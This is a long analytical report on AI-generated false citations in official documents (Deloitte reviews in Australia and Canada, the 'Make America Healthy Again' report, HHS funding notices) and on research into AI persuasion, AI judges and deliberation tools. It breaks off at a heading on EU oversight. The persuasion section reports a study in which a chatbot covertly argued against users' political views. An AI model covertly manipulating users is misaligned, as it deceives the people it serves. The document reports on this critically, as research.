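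Newsday (2025) reports that Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, alerted the media to problems in Deloitte's report. On 22 August the Australian Financial Review put his concerns to the department. The legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had confirmed that two books Deloitte attributed to her did not exist, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not seem to exist either. Five days later the newspaper asked about a quotation from *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case against Robodebt. That earlier scheme had used software to raise unlawful welfare debts. Deloitte had quoted "Justice Davis" at paragraphs 25 and 26, but the judge's name is Davies, her orders have no such paragraphs, and the quoted words do not appear in them.

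According to the invented quotation, the government could not lawfully reduce a person's entitlements on an assumption unsupported by evidence. A jobseeker challenging a suspended payment might well have copied it into an appeal because they trusted a report on the government's website.

News accounts give different numbers of errors because they count different things. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of the Financial Review's story, mentions three nonexistent academic references and more than a dozen deletions. Both figures could be right, since one invented book by Crawford appeared in six footnotes. The best guide is DEWR's own line-by-line check of the Final Report, which had 141 footnotes, some with several sources. The checkers flagged about 45 entries and could not find about 14 of the works cited. Many of the other flags were for small slips, such as a misspelled name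 or the wrong Senate committee, so 45 overstates the number of false sources. The Associated Press gives the report's length as 237 pages and VT News' *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors* gives 273, probably because someone swapped two digits.

In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte confirmed that it had used AI. It said that DEWR had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's computer code. Shortly before delivery, Deloitte's team had also used ChatGPT and the firm's in-house tool, MyAssist, to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of *Amato*. If some draft citations gave little more than an author's name, the tools may have made up the rest, which would explain why the invented works carried real scholars' names.

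### Deloitte's changing explanation

On 22 August Deloitte proposed to tell the press that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". The department's deputy secretary, whom a second DEWR release identifies as Tania Rishniw, would not comment on or approve the statement. That evening Deloitte wrote to her that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. The questions about the *Amato* quotation arrived the following week, and Rishniw then demanded a personal assurance that Deloitte would verify the whole report.

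Deloitte gave a fuller account in its letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, which was considering whether the errors counted as a "Significant Event" under the government's agreement with its consultants. Deloitte wrote that the team had been trained in responsible AI use and had reviewed the AI output, but that the review had missed some errors. In October senators questioned DEWR about the review (Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee, *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26*, 2025). Five days after that hearing, the firm's chief executive apologised in a letter, writing that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

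The September and October explanations are hard to reconcile. If the team did the required checks and still missed six citations of a nonexistent book, the checks were inadequate, but if it skipped them, the procedure may have been fine. Neither letter says who reviewed the footnotes or how.

The public learned about the AI after both departments did. A corrected report, dated 26 September, went online on 3 October, just before a long weekend. It disclosed a tool chain based on GPT-4o and hosted on DEWR's systems. That description fits the code-analysis tool DEWR had approved, but Deloitte had told Finance that the false citations came from the tools it used for formatting.

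Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, the amount disclosed to senators was A$97,587, about 22% of the contract, and Finance had learned of the errors from the media. DEWR's page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), lists another replacement after the refund, on 3 February 2026, "to address identified corrections", but does not specify the corrections.

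Deloitte had to answer for the report by explaining itself to two departments, apologising and returning money. But it answered to its client and the Senate, and jobseekers could question it only through them.

### Did the findings survive?

The corrected version of Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) says the updates "in no way impact or affect" its findings and recommendations, while a critic quoted by RealKM thought the recommendations could no longer be trusted. Both claims are too broad because different parts of the review relied on different evidence.

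A false citation can be attached to a sentence the author would have written without it. It can also be one of several supports for a finding, in which case the others still support it. If it is the only support, the finding may still be true, but the report no longer gives a reason to believe it.

Deloitte reached the review's main conclusion mostly by comparing the code with the legislation and interviewing staff. *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, by ACOSS, the national body for welfare charities, summarises that conclusion as a failure to provide assurance that the system operates lawfully. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated the framework and, according to Austaxpolicy, found earlier in August that agencies' cancellations of payments under it were unlawful. Both inquiries drew partly on information from DEWR, so they were not completely independent,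 but neither finding depended on Crawford's nonexistent book.

The code analysis deserves some caution, though, because an AI tool helped with it. Deloitte's admission that its review had missed errors covered this tool's output as well as that of the formatting tools. Readers outside the project could search for a book and find that it does not exist, but they could not check whether the tool had misread a line of code.

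The errors in the legal passages were more serious. One footnote cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act, but DEWR's checkers said those sections do not exist. Readers need the section numbers to repeat the review's comparison of the software with the statute. The *Amato* quotation also gave a false impression of the case. The parties had agreed to the real orders, so those orders carry less weight as precedent than a judge's reasoned ruling.

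Deloitte probably did not draw some of its claims from the sources it cited, because it could replace those sources without changing the sentences. It had cited six different page ranges in the invented book, and its corrections cited the same real book chapter in all six places, without page numbers. If the team had taken six separate points from that chapter, it could presumably have given the page numbers. Deloitte also replaced Adams's supposed article about social security with one about the structure of the information commissioner's office, introduced by "Cf", a lawyer's abbreviation for "compare".

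This supports Deloitte's claim that the corrections did not affect its findings, but only by casting doubt on its account of its methods. Deloitte's original *Statement of Assurance* listed a review of academic literature among its sources of evidence, and one of the two examples in the footnote was Crawford's nonexistent book.

A few claims may have lost their support. Deloitte recommended an overall strategy for developing the system and cited an article by the welfare law scholar Terry Carney, under the wrong title. The journalist wrote in an email that Carney's article argued against "excessive restricted conditionality" and did not justify Deloitte's modular design. Deloitte replied that the perceived conflict was "misguided" and that modular software would leave more room for human assessment. Deloitte may be right, but this is its own argument, and citing Carney does not support it.

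Brookes, in *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*, treated the international comparison as one of the review's most striking results. DEWR's checkers found the sources on New Zealand, Denmark, Britain and the Netherlands, but not the article about Sweden. Unless Deloitte had other evidence about Sweden, that part of the comparison is unsupported.

A source marked "accurate" in DEWR's table may not support the sentence it follows, because the table mainly records whether the source exists and matches its description. The checkers also erred in accepting one of Carney's articles as accurate in both the Statement and the Final Report, which cite different journals for it.

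### What a reader would need to see

The most useful document would be the draft from before Deloitte's team put the citations into the AI tools, when, according to the letter to Finance, the team already had a complete source list. If that list included the chapter that later replaced Crawford's book, someone at Deloitte had at least found a real source and the tool garbled it. If it did not, Deloitte found the chapter only after the newspaper asked questions. A marked-up comparison of the three published versions would show whether any conclusion changed along with its footnote.

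To check the main finding, a reader would need the interview records and code test results, with a note of which finding each one supports. Many footnotes cite interviews and documents "held on file". In its table, DEWR marks these as accurate and notes that some are not publicly available. The public therefore could not check the most important evidence for the main finding, only the academic references, which mattered least to it.

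### Newfoundland and the White House

A month after the apology, Deloitte had the same problem in Canada. The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, found false citations in a health workforce plan that had cost the province about C$1.6 million. In *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, Paoli (2025) described fake studies attributed to real researchers. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI for a small number of citations but not to write the report. It promised to correct the citations and stood by its recommendations.

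Some of the invented papers supported claims about cost-effectiveness, so they are hard to dismiss as incidental. If the plan cited a nonexistent study to show that paying nurses a bonus costs less than hiring agency staff, the province would not know whether the bonus saves money, or how much. To replace the citation, Deloitte would need another study that measured the same thing.

The US government had given a similar defence that May. A presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. The report had more than 500 citations, and within days the news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the cited sources did not exist. One was a paper on teenage anxiety whose supposed lead author, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, said she had not written it. The White House blamed formatting. The government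 posted a corrected version and said the substance was unchanged.

The administration did not say whether anyone had used AI. The Washington Post found that some of the web addresses contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to references. The marker is strong evidence that someone used the software for at least those entries, but it does not show that AI wrote the text. The main consequence was bad publicity.

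### Seven footnotes on "body literacy"

Official documents with suspected AI errors kept appearing in 2026. In June, *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collected five examples from governments. That month the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which Kennedy runs, issued new funding notices for its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program. The notices led to the best-documented case of the year. They required every grant recipient to teach "body literacy", which HHS described as understanding how a healthy body functions.

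The notices cited seven articles in support. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for two counties and two health and education groups suing HHS, checked all seven and reported the results in a sworn declaration. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), two articles appeared to be invented. Three more had real authors but the wrong journals, and titles close to those of articles the authors had published elsewhere. The real articles did not support the claims either. HHS cited one on teenagers' decisions about sex, but it was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. Crosscheck also says that five of the footnotes "were not real", which is too strong for the three that correspond to real articles.

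On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" for which HHS cited them, and called this a hallmark of AI-generated citations. The suspicion is well founded, but HHS has not confirmed that anyone used AI.

The missing evidence mattered in this case because Congress had reserved three-quarters of the programme's money for repeating approaches that rigorous evaluation had already proved effective. HHS required body literacy for those grants while conceding in the same notice a "near absence" of standards for teaching it. Deloitte could replace a source and keep the sentence it supported, but HHS would find that harder because US courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted. According to Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026), the government promised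 that the full record would later show reasoned decision-making.

Cooper found the HHS policy probably unlawful, mainly because it imposed unexplained conditions that Congress had not intended and because unrebutted evidence showed that teaching only abstinence generally does not work. He might well have blocked it even if all seven cited articles had been genuine.

*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) stopped HHS from implementing the policy until a final ruling. But it did not restore about $67 million in grants that HHS had already ended, Common Dreams reported, so some programmes remained without money even though their side had won the injunction.

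| Document | Who found the errors | Correction | Main consequence | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's welfare review, Australia | An academic, Christopher Rudge | New versions in October 2025 and February 2026 | Partial refund, apology, questions in the Senate | Confirmed |
| Deloitte's health workforce plan, Newfoundland and Labrador | A news site, The Independent | Promised in November 2025 | Bad publicity | Confirmed for some citations |
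| "Make America Healthy Again" report, US | A news outlet, NOTUS | New version within days | Bad publicity | Suspected |
| HHS funding notices, US | A lawyer for the plaintiffs | None reported | Court blocked the policy for now | Suspected |

### Why policy reports get less checking

People challenged the HHS notices in court because the notices set conditions for money they needed. Even then, HHS argued that most of the plaintiffs had no right to challenge the notices because they had not applied for the new grants. Nobody could have brought such a case over the footnotes in Deloitte's review, because the review only gave advice. A court can set aside an unlawful rule, but a badly sourced report stays in circulation until its publisher decides to replace it.

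When a report has no opponent to check it, the client is the obvious substitute, but its motives are mixed. DEWR wanted an accurate review. It also wanted the Final Report that week, and a scandal over the footnotes would embarrass the department as well as Deloitte. DEWR staff checked the references thoroughly only after a journalist called.

Without an opponent, checking depends on whether any reader happens to do it. Suppose 20 specialists read a report, and each has a 5% chance of looking up a particular false reference. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

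1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An opposing lawyer with a 90% chance of checking a citation would be about as likely to check it as a group of 45 readers who each had a 5% chance. A famous report can attract that many readers, which may be why the false citations in the "Make America Healthy Again" report were found within days. A county's review of its bus timetable might have fewer than five.

Readers who check a policy report can usually see only what its author chose to publish. A party to a lawsuit can often demand the other side's documents, but Deloitte had no general duty to publish its interviews, drafts or prompts. Most of what is known about how the false citations got into its report comes from letters and emails that the government released under freedom of information law after the press exposed the problem.

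Errors in a civil grand jury's report are more likely to be caught than errors in most policy reports. If the report falsely accuses a county department of closing complaints without inspections, the department has the records to disprove the finding and a strong motive to use them, and the county must reply in writing. But the department would have little reason to object if the AI reported that inspectors had visited every site when they had visited almost none, and the residents who had complained might never see those records.

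## How authoritative AI analysis affects public deliberation

One fear about official AI analysis is that people will stop arguing about it. Residents who never see a county's inspection records can still argue about a report on them, and a false finding does less damage if they do. For the arguing to stop, readers would first have to find AI-written analysis credible and defer to it, by adopting its conclusion or accepting a decision based on it. Officials and citizens would then have to stop contesting it. After that, views might narrow or errors might spread from one document to the next.

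Researchers have tested fairly often whether people find AI analysis credible and defer to it, though seldom with official documents. They have hardly tested whether people stop objecting. Evidence that people find an analysis credible or defer to it is only weak evidence that they will stop objecting, because someone can find a report convincing and still write to the council to object.

### Legal advice with and without a label

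Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, asked 100 UK adults to rate from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on answers to 18 short legal problems. ChatGPT-4o wrote half of the answers and lawyers wrote the other half. Participants who did not know the source rated the AI advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74, a medium-sized difference (0.55 standard deviations). Those who knew the source rated them 7.42 and 7.30, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, another 78 people who did not know the source showed a smaller preference for the AI advice, 7.08 to 6.82.

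The labels seem to have raised the lawyers' ratings without lowering the AI's, which was slightly higher when people knew the source of the advice. With 50 people in each group, this could be chance, but it gives some reason to doubt that a notice saying "AI helped write this" will make readers more sceptical. In a third experiment, 110 people told the two kinds of text apart more often than they would have by guessing, so the preference for the AI's advice probably does not depend on mistaking the AI for a lawyer.

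The ratings measured confidence, not whether the advice was right. In one problem, the person asking had misnamed the law on a traffic ticket. ChatGPT-4o repeated the wrong name and explained what that law prohibited, while the lawyer worked out which Act the ticket probably referred to.

People can distrust AI in general and still trust a particular text. In a National Center for State Courts poll, only 31% of respondents thought AI would help state courts work faster and more efficiently, according to 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong*.

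### Persuasion in the laboratory and in ordinary use

People in persuasion experiments change their minds as well as giving high ratings. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rate it again. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions. These debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The table compares each group of humans with the AI systems, which moved opinion by about 13 points.

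| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with a non-political chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The advantage seems to come mostly from how much information the AI can supply in the time available. At a public meeting, one side could use AI to make more claims than the other had time to answer. Speed would matter less in a written consultation open for two months.

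An official report is a fixed text, so the effect of a static message is more relevant than that of a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a static message the model had written. The message alone must therefore have moved opinion by about 7 points (2.94 divided by 0.41). A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

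AI can also make a policy issue feel personal. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about their own life under a possible future policy. Participants who wrote about satellite cybersecurity changed their policy attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations more than those who read an expert's account of the subject. For science funding, the difference was only 0.16, and writing about an unrelated topic changed attitudes almost as much as writing the story did.

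All of these experiments ensured that participants received the persuasive material. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some participants' existing views of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert arguments shifted opinion by about 1 percentage point, and possibly not at all, while the open conversation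 shifted it by about 21.

The quiet version mostly failed because basic income rarely came up. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it, but 40% of the group still never had a conversation that mentioned it. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations.

Most residents seldom come across a county report, so they are probably like the ordinary chatbot users. The officials who must answer the report are more like participants in a survey experiment, because they have to read the argument. AI analysis could therefore have little effect on public opinion and still influence the few people who make the decision. None of these experiments presented the text as a ruling or commissioned review, so they do not show how much an official signature would add to its influence.

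### Fairness in a robot court

People are more likely to obey the law if they think its procedures are fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave 1,710 Americans a short story about a man who was refused a refund, denied bail or given the maximum sentence. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and the story described both as highly competent. Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a seven-point scale.

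A larger experiment with 5,086 people used only the bail story and found that people rated human judges 0.58 points fairer than algorithms. A hearing raised the ratings by 0.29 points, and a decision process that outsiders could follow raised them by 0.30. Together these roughly equal the gap, so people saw an algorithm with both features as about as fair as a human judge with neither. A human judge with both would still be rated fairer than an algorithm with both, because the features helped both kinds of judge by similar amounts.

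The researchers also analyzed the gap statistically and attributed about 29% of it to beliefs about accuracy, 27% to beliefs about thoroughness, and only 2% to whether the defendant seemed to have had a chance to speak. The method depends on assumptions that nobody can check, but it suggests that evidence of accuracy might win over many people who now prefer human judges.

People may accept AI analysis more easily when a human reviews it. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 people that added a judge who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final word. This closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, even when the judge barely reviewed the recommendation. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. *AI, Human,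 and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found, among 264 people, that rulings by a human and AI together seemed about as fair as rulings by a human alone.

This is a problem for accountability because reviewers miss many AI errors, and the public apparently gives a careless review as much credit as a careful one. A court that wanted public approval would therefore have little reason to pay for a careful review.

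Reactions vary between people. Human review only partly closed the gap among Black liberals. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude surveys, cites a US study in which racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority group did. Both results would make sense if some people already had less confidence in human judges, though neither study shows this. In another experiment, *Ruled by robots* (2024), over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a person for deciding how to redistribute money, but participants rated the decisions made by people more favorably.

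### What officials do with AI text

In the largest experiment on officials, now several years old, Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,000 emails on six issues to more than 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote half of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the rest, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports virtually identical response rates for the two kinds of email on gun control and health policy. A reply suggests that the office took the sender for a real constituent, but it does not show that anyone accepted the argument.

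There is less evidence on AI-written briefings, which probably matter more. *GenAI*, a study of how Italian policymakers value AI-made summaries of research, did not yet have a first draft. But politicians do use chatbots for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, has said he asks ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on policy (Tavares, 2025, *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*).

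Outsiders have trouble finding out how much AI analysis affects decisions. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, filed a freedom of information request about chatbot use by the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. It was told that he does not use chatbots "in his capacity as Digital Minister", although he has said he uses them for one to two hours a day to structure his thinking.

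Using a chatbot does not necessarily make a minister more deferential. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, notes that ministers could use one to learn about a subject quickly and challenge their officials better. They could also become attached to superficial arguments, which would make it harder for officials to give good advice.

### Whether people stop objecting

To test whether AI analysis discourages objections, a court could randomly choose which losing parties to tell that AI helped draft the ruling, then compare how often each group appeals. An agency could run a similar test with draft rules and count public comments. The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan counted appeals, but it was not designed to test whether AI use discouraged litigants from appealing.

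People have challenged AI errors in court rulings, the Deloitte review and the US funding notices, so objection is still possible. But these cases don't show how often people felt unable to question a document and gave up.

Any decline in public comment would also need to be compared with how little such comment achieved before. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined three countries that asked the public about AI risks and policy. Few people took part, and officials did not appear responsive to those who did. If fewer people comment in future, it may be because they think officials ignore comments, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the government's analysis.

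### Petitions that sound alike

There is better evidence that AI narrows public argument, at least in its wording. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) collected 1.5 million petitions and compared the countries before and after the tool's introduction.

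When the tool was available, the typical petition was 54 words (49%) longer. Petitions also became more alike, with the average similarity between two petitions rising by about 0.056 from 0.240, on a scale from −1 to 1. Independent raters thought the new petitions were better written and more persuasive, but these petitions did no better at attracting signatures or comments. The share that received a comment within a month fell by 2.5 percentage points, though this could be due to chance.

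People's demands may still differ when their wording becomes similar. Two neighbourhoods could use the same phrases to ask for different bus routes. But if polished petitions leave out local details, officials may learn less from them. A resident's clumsy sentence about the 7.40 bus leaving before the school gates open would be more useful to officials than a paragraph on accessible transport.

Researchers could also trace how often later reports, speeches and court filings repeat a false finding, and whether those repetitions are later corrected. The studies of persuasion and petitions did not do this, so they do not show that AI errors spread further than human ones.

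### An AI mediator

AI can also help people deliberate. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a mediator they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted several possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings to choose a statement, then revised it after the members criticised it.

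The project's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated the AI's as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views moved closer together, and the successful statements took account of dissenting opinions as well as the majority's. The team replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

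The project tested models that are now old, and the human mediators were not experienced professionals. A more basic criticism is that participants wrote to the system instead of talking to one another, so they might agree on a statement without learning why a neighbour disagreed. The system also did not check facts. If everyone in a group had believed the false finding about uninspected complaints, it could have produced a fair and popular statement demanding that the wrong people resign.

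Convergence can therefore be good or bad. Finding a compromise on bus fares is an achievement, but a group loses something if it drops a correct objection because the compromise reads well. A measure of agreement would count both outcomes as successes.

### Cheaper criticism

AI can help an agency write a 200-page report, and it can also help a resident scrutinize that report. A resident could ask a model to list every claim about cost, find the evidence for each and suggest questions for the next council meeting. Until recently, this would have required a lawyer or two weeks of free time.

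*AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for analysing laws and policies about AI. It holds 3,653 versions of documents from city, state and national governments, divided into passages labelled with their page and edition. To answer a question, the system finds relevant passages, drafts an answer, checks each statement against the text and removes any that the text doesn't support. Users can open the passage behind any citation. They can also ask for an explanation from the viewpoint of, for example, a civilian or a policymaker, and draft a change to a bill.

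When the answer to a question could be anywhere in the collection, the system found 83.0% of the relevant passages on average, compared with 80.5% for the best simpler search method. A resident could still miss an exception that changes what a rule means.

Twenty-four people aged 18 to 24 who knew little about two AI bills tried the system, and they mostly asked how the bills would work in practice. One noticed that a chatbot bill required companies to keep certain data for 60 days, and asked what would happen to the data afterwards. An official drafting the bill should be able to answer that question.

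The study also offers small-scale evidence for the fear that people will defer to AI. Several participants trusted the answers more because they included citations, but participants rarely opened the citations. One praised the ability to "cross-check and cross-verify the sources" and then admitted to not having checked any.

Even so, cheap tools could make a large difference to reports that few people read. If five readers each have a 5% chance of looking up a particular false reference, the chance that at least one of them does is about 23%. If a tool raised each reader's chance to 15%, it would be:

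1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

However, if all five used the same tool and it accepted the false reference, they would all miss it.

Criticism that is easy to produce can also overwhelm the people who have to read it. Tech Policy Press' *Governments are using AI to draft legislation. What could possibly go wrong?* warns that foreign states or others could flood a consultation with so many plausible submissions that the genuine ones get lost. Officials might then use AI to summarise the responses, and a resident who found a real mistake would depend on a model to pick it out from thousands of invented complaints.

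The effect of AI-assisted analysis on public deliberation depends largely on whether anyone has to reply to it. Nobody had a duty to answer the Change.org petitions, however well written. Where the law requires a reply, as it does for a grand jury's findings or significant comments on a proposed US rule, one precise question from a resident using a chatbot could have more effect than a thousand signatures. AI-Voyager does not yet have a channel through which a legislature must reply.

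### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Some objections to AI analysis would remain even if it made public decisions more accurate. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher used "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and analyse the information behind public decisions, limiting how far people can participate in or understand those decisions. He was mainly concerned about opacity, because he argued that a legitimate procedure must leave room for human participation and comprehension. Even if the results are good, the procedure loses some of its legitimacy when officials rely on algorithms whose reasoning is too complex for people to follow.

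Danaher adapted his argument from David Estlund's argument against epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. Estlund accepted that some people may be better at finding the right answer, but thought that others could still reasonably reject their authority. Danaher considered several remedies, including human review, enhancing people's abilities and closer partnerships between people and machines, but doubted that any would fully work.

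He was writing before modern chatbots, about systems that might produce a score without reasons people could understand. A language model can write pages of reasons, but they may not be the ones behind its conclusion. This matters less for a public report, because people can check published evidence, like the cracked bridge beam, without knowing anything about the model.

Danaher's worry is more serious when the important step happens outside the published text. Suppose a county uses AI to choose 50 complaint files out of 10,000, and an auditor writes a clear report about those 50. Residents could understand the whole report and still be unable to tell why the other 9,950 files were left out.

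### The comparison with experts

Citizens have long relied on reasoning they cannot follow. Few people could check a central bank's inflation forecast or the safety case for a nuclear plant. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia point out that human decision-makers can also be secretive or mistaken about their own reasons, which applies to experts too. Participants in their study valued an understandable decision about equally from a human and an algorithm, so they did not seem to demand more openness from the algorithm.

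If citizens can legitimately depend on experts, relying on analysis they do not understand is not wrong in itself. It matters more that someone else understands it. A rival engineer, for example, can check a nuclear plant's safety case for mistakes. Experts can check AI analysis in the same way if its data and methods are open and enough people still have the skill to repeat the work. Danaher's argument is strongest where no human expert can follow the reasoning, because then nobody can check it on citizens' behalf.

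When analyses are produced with AI, it is harder to judge whether they are independent. Two auditors from competing firms may share some assumptions from their training, but two firms may also be using the same model without disclosing it. Suppose the county disputes the finding about uninspected complaints and pays for a second opinion. A human auditor might call an inspector and learn why the column in the log is blank. If the second firm gives the same log to the same model, the county may receive the same mistake, and residents will think that two experts agree.

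## Which safeguards keep a person answerable

Requiring firms to name the AI model they used could help a county that pays for a second opinion avoid getting the same mistake from both firms. But it would not help a department that wants a published finding withdrawn, because that takes someone with the power to correct the report. The table groups the main safeguards by when they take effect.

| Stage | Safeguard | Who must act | Who can enforce it | What it could stop |
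|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Ban on a task | Judges, jurors, officials | Court leaders, employers | Reasons that no person worked out |
| Before use | Approved tools and training | Court or agency | Employer | Leaks and untested tools |
| Before use | Contract terms | Agency and supplier | Agency | Suppliers hiding how they use AI |
| Drafting | Source checks | Drafter | Signer | Invented or misquoted sources |
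| Drafting | Records of prompts and changes | Drafter | Employer, auditor or court | Errors that nobody can trace |
| Drafting | Second reviewer | Colleague with the original evidence | Head of the office | Errors the drafter missed |
| Publication | Disclosure | Publisher | Court or regulator | Readers not knowing what to check |
| Publication | Sign-off | Named person | Court, client or legislature | Having nobody to question |
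| Afterwards | Appeal | Losing party | Higher court | A wrong decision standing |
| Afterwards | Correction | Publisher | Client, court or legislature | Others repeating the error |
| Afterwards | Refund | Supplier | Client | The public paying for defective work |
| Afterwards | Discipline | Professional or judicial regulator | The same regulator | Carelessness and concealment |

California's court rules are in force. The European Union has enacted a duty of human oversight but postponed it, while New York's bill on disciplining judges and Ontario's recommendations are still proposals.

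### Before anyone uses the tool

Quebec's chief judges advise against using AI for any part of a judge's reasoning, but California decided against a ban. Its Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, received 19 comments on a draft in 2025, and six of them asked it to forbid AI for tasks such as writing opinions. One commenter wanted to ban AI for any task that might affect the substance of a decision. The council's AI task force replied, in a report included with the council's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025), that this would rule out trusted legal research tools and even some grammar checkers. The task force thought the state's code of judicial ethics likely already stops judges from having AI decide issues or write their opinions, and it left further guidance to the judges' ethics committees. This leaves a Los Angeles judge who is editing an AI draft of a tentative ruling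 without a clear rule to follow.

The council instead adopted rule 10.430, in force since 1 September 2025. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), every court that does not prohibit generative AI had to adopt a policy on it by 15 December 2025. The policy must cover everything court staff do with AI, and everything judges do with it except deciding cases. It must bar them from entering nonpublic information into a public AI system, meaning one that lets outsiders see the information or train AI on it. The first draft applied only to courts that permitted AI, until a San Francisco judge pointed out that a court could escape the rule by having no position. The gap could have been large, since Bloomberg Law's *California State Courts Given Model Policy for Generative AI Use* (2025) reported that 38 courts were using generative AI or planned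 to.

New York's state courts let employees use only approved AI tools, and only after a training course, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). CBA National's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026) reports that Canadian prosecutors may use pre-approved prompts in Microsoft Copilot for legal memos and research. The prosecutor still has to check the answer, because approving a prompt does not control what Copilot produces.

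Lists are hard to enforce when AI comes built into ordinary software. Santa Barbara Superior Court (2025) warns in its policy that Adobe Acrobat has an optional AI assistant and that Google search has an "AI Overview". The nonexistent case in the English prosecutor's record reportedly came from an AI answer to an internet search, and she may not have thought she was using an AI tool.

Court rules do not bind consultants, so an agency has to control their work through contracts. DEWR had agreed to let Deloitte use one AI tool to analyse code, but Deloitte's team used other tools on the citations. A contract could require a firm to name every tool, keep its drafts and let the client inspect them. It could also let the client hold back the last payment until someone has opened every cited source. These terms would give the client power before publication, when errors are easy to correct, although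 a client on a tight deadline may not use it.

Commenters in California also asked for rules on procurement and record-keeping. The task force left them out because its invitation to comment had not expressly covered those topics, but said it was still considering them. Ontario may go further. The Law Commission of Ontario, a law reform body, makes 29 recommendations in *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), its report on police, prosecutors and courts. They include procurement requirements, standard risk assessments and a dedicated supervisory body (Law Commission of Ontario, *Project Overview*). The commission wants the province to put the main requirements into law, either by amending its Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act of 2024 or by passing new legislation. The recommendations are not yet binding, and *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026)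 quotes the commission's statement that no Canadian government has yet regulated the use of AI by police or criminal courts.

### The EU's postponed oversight duty

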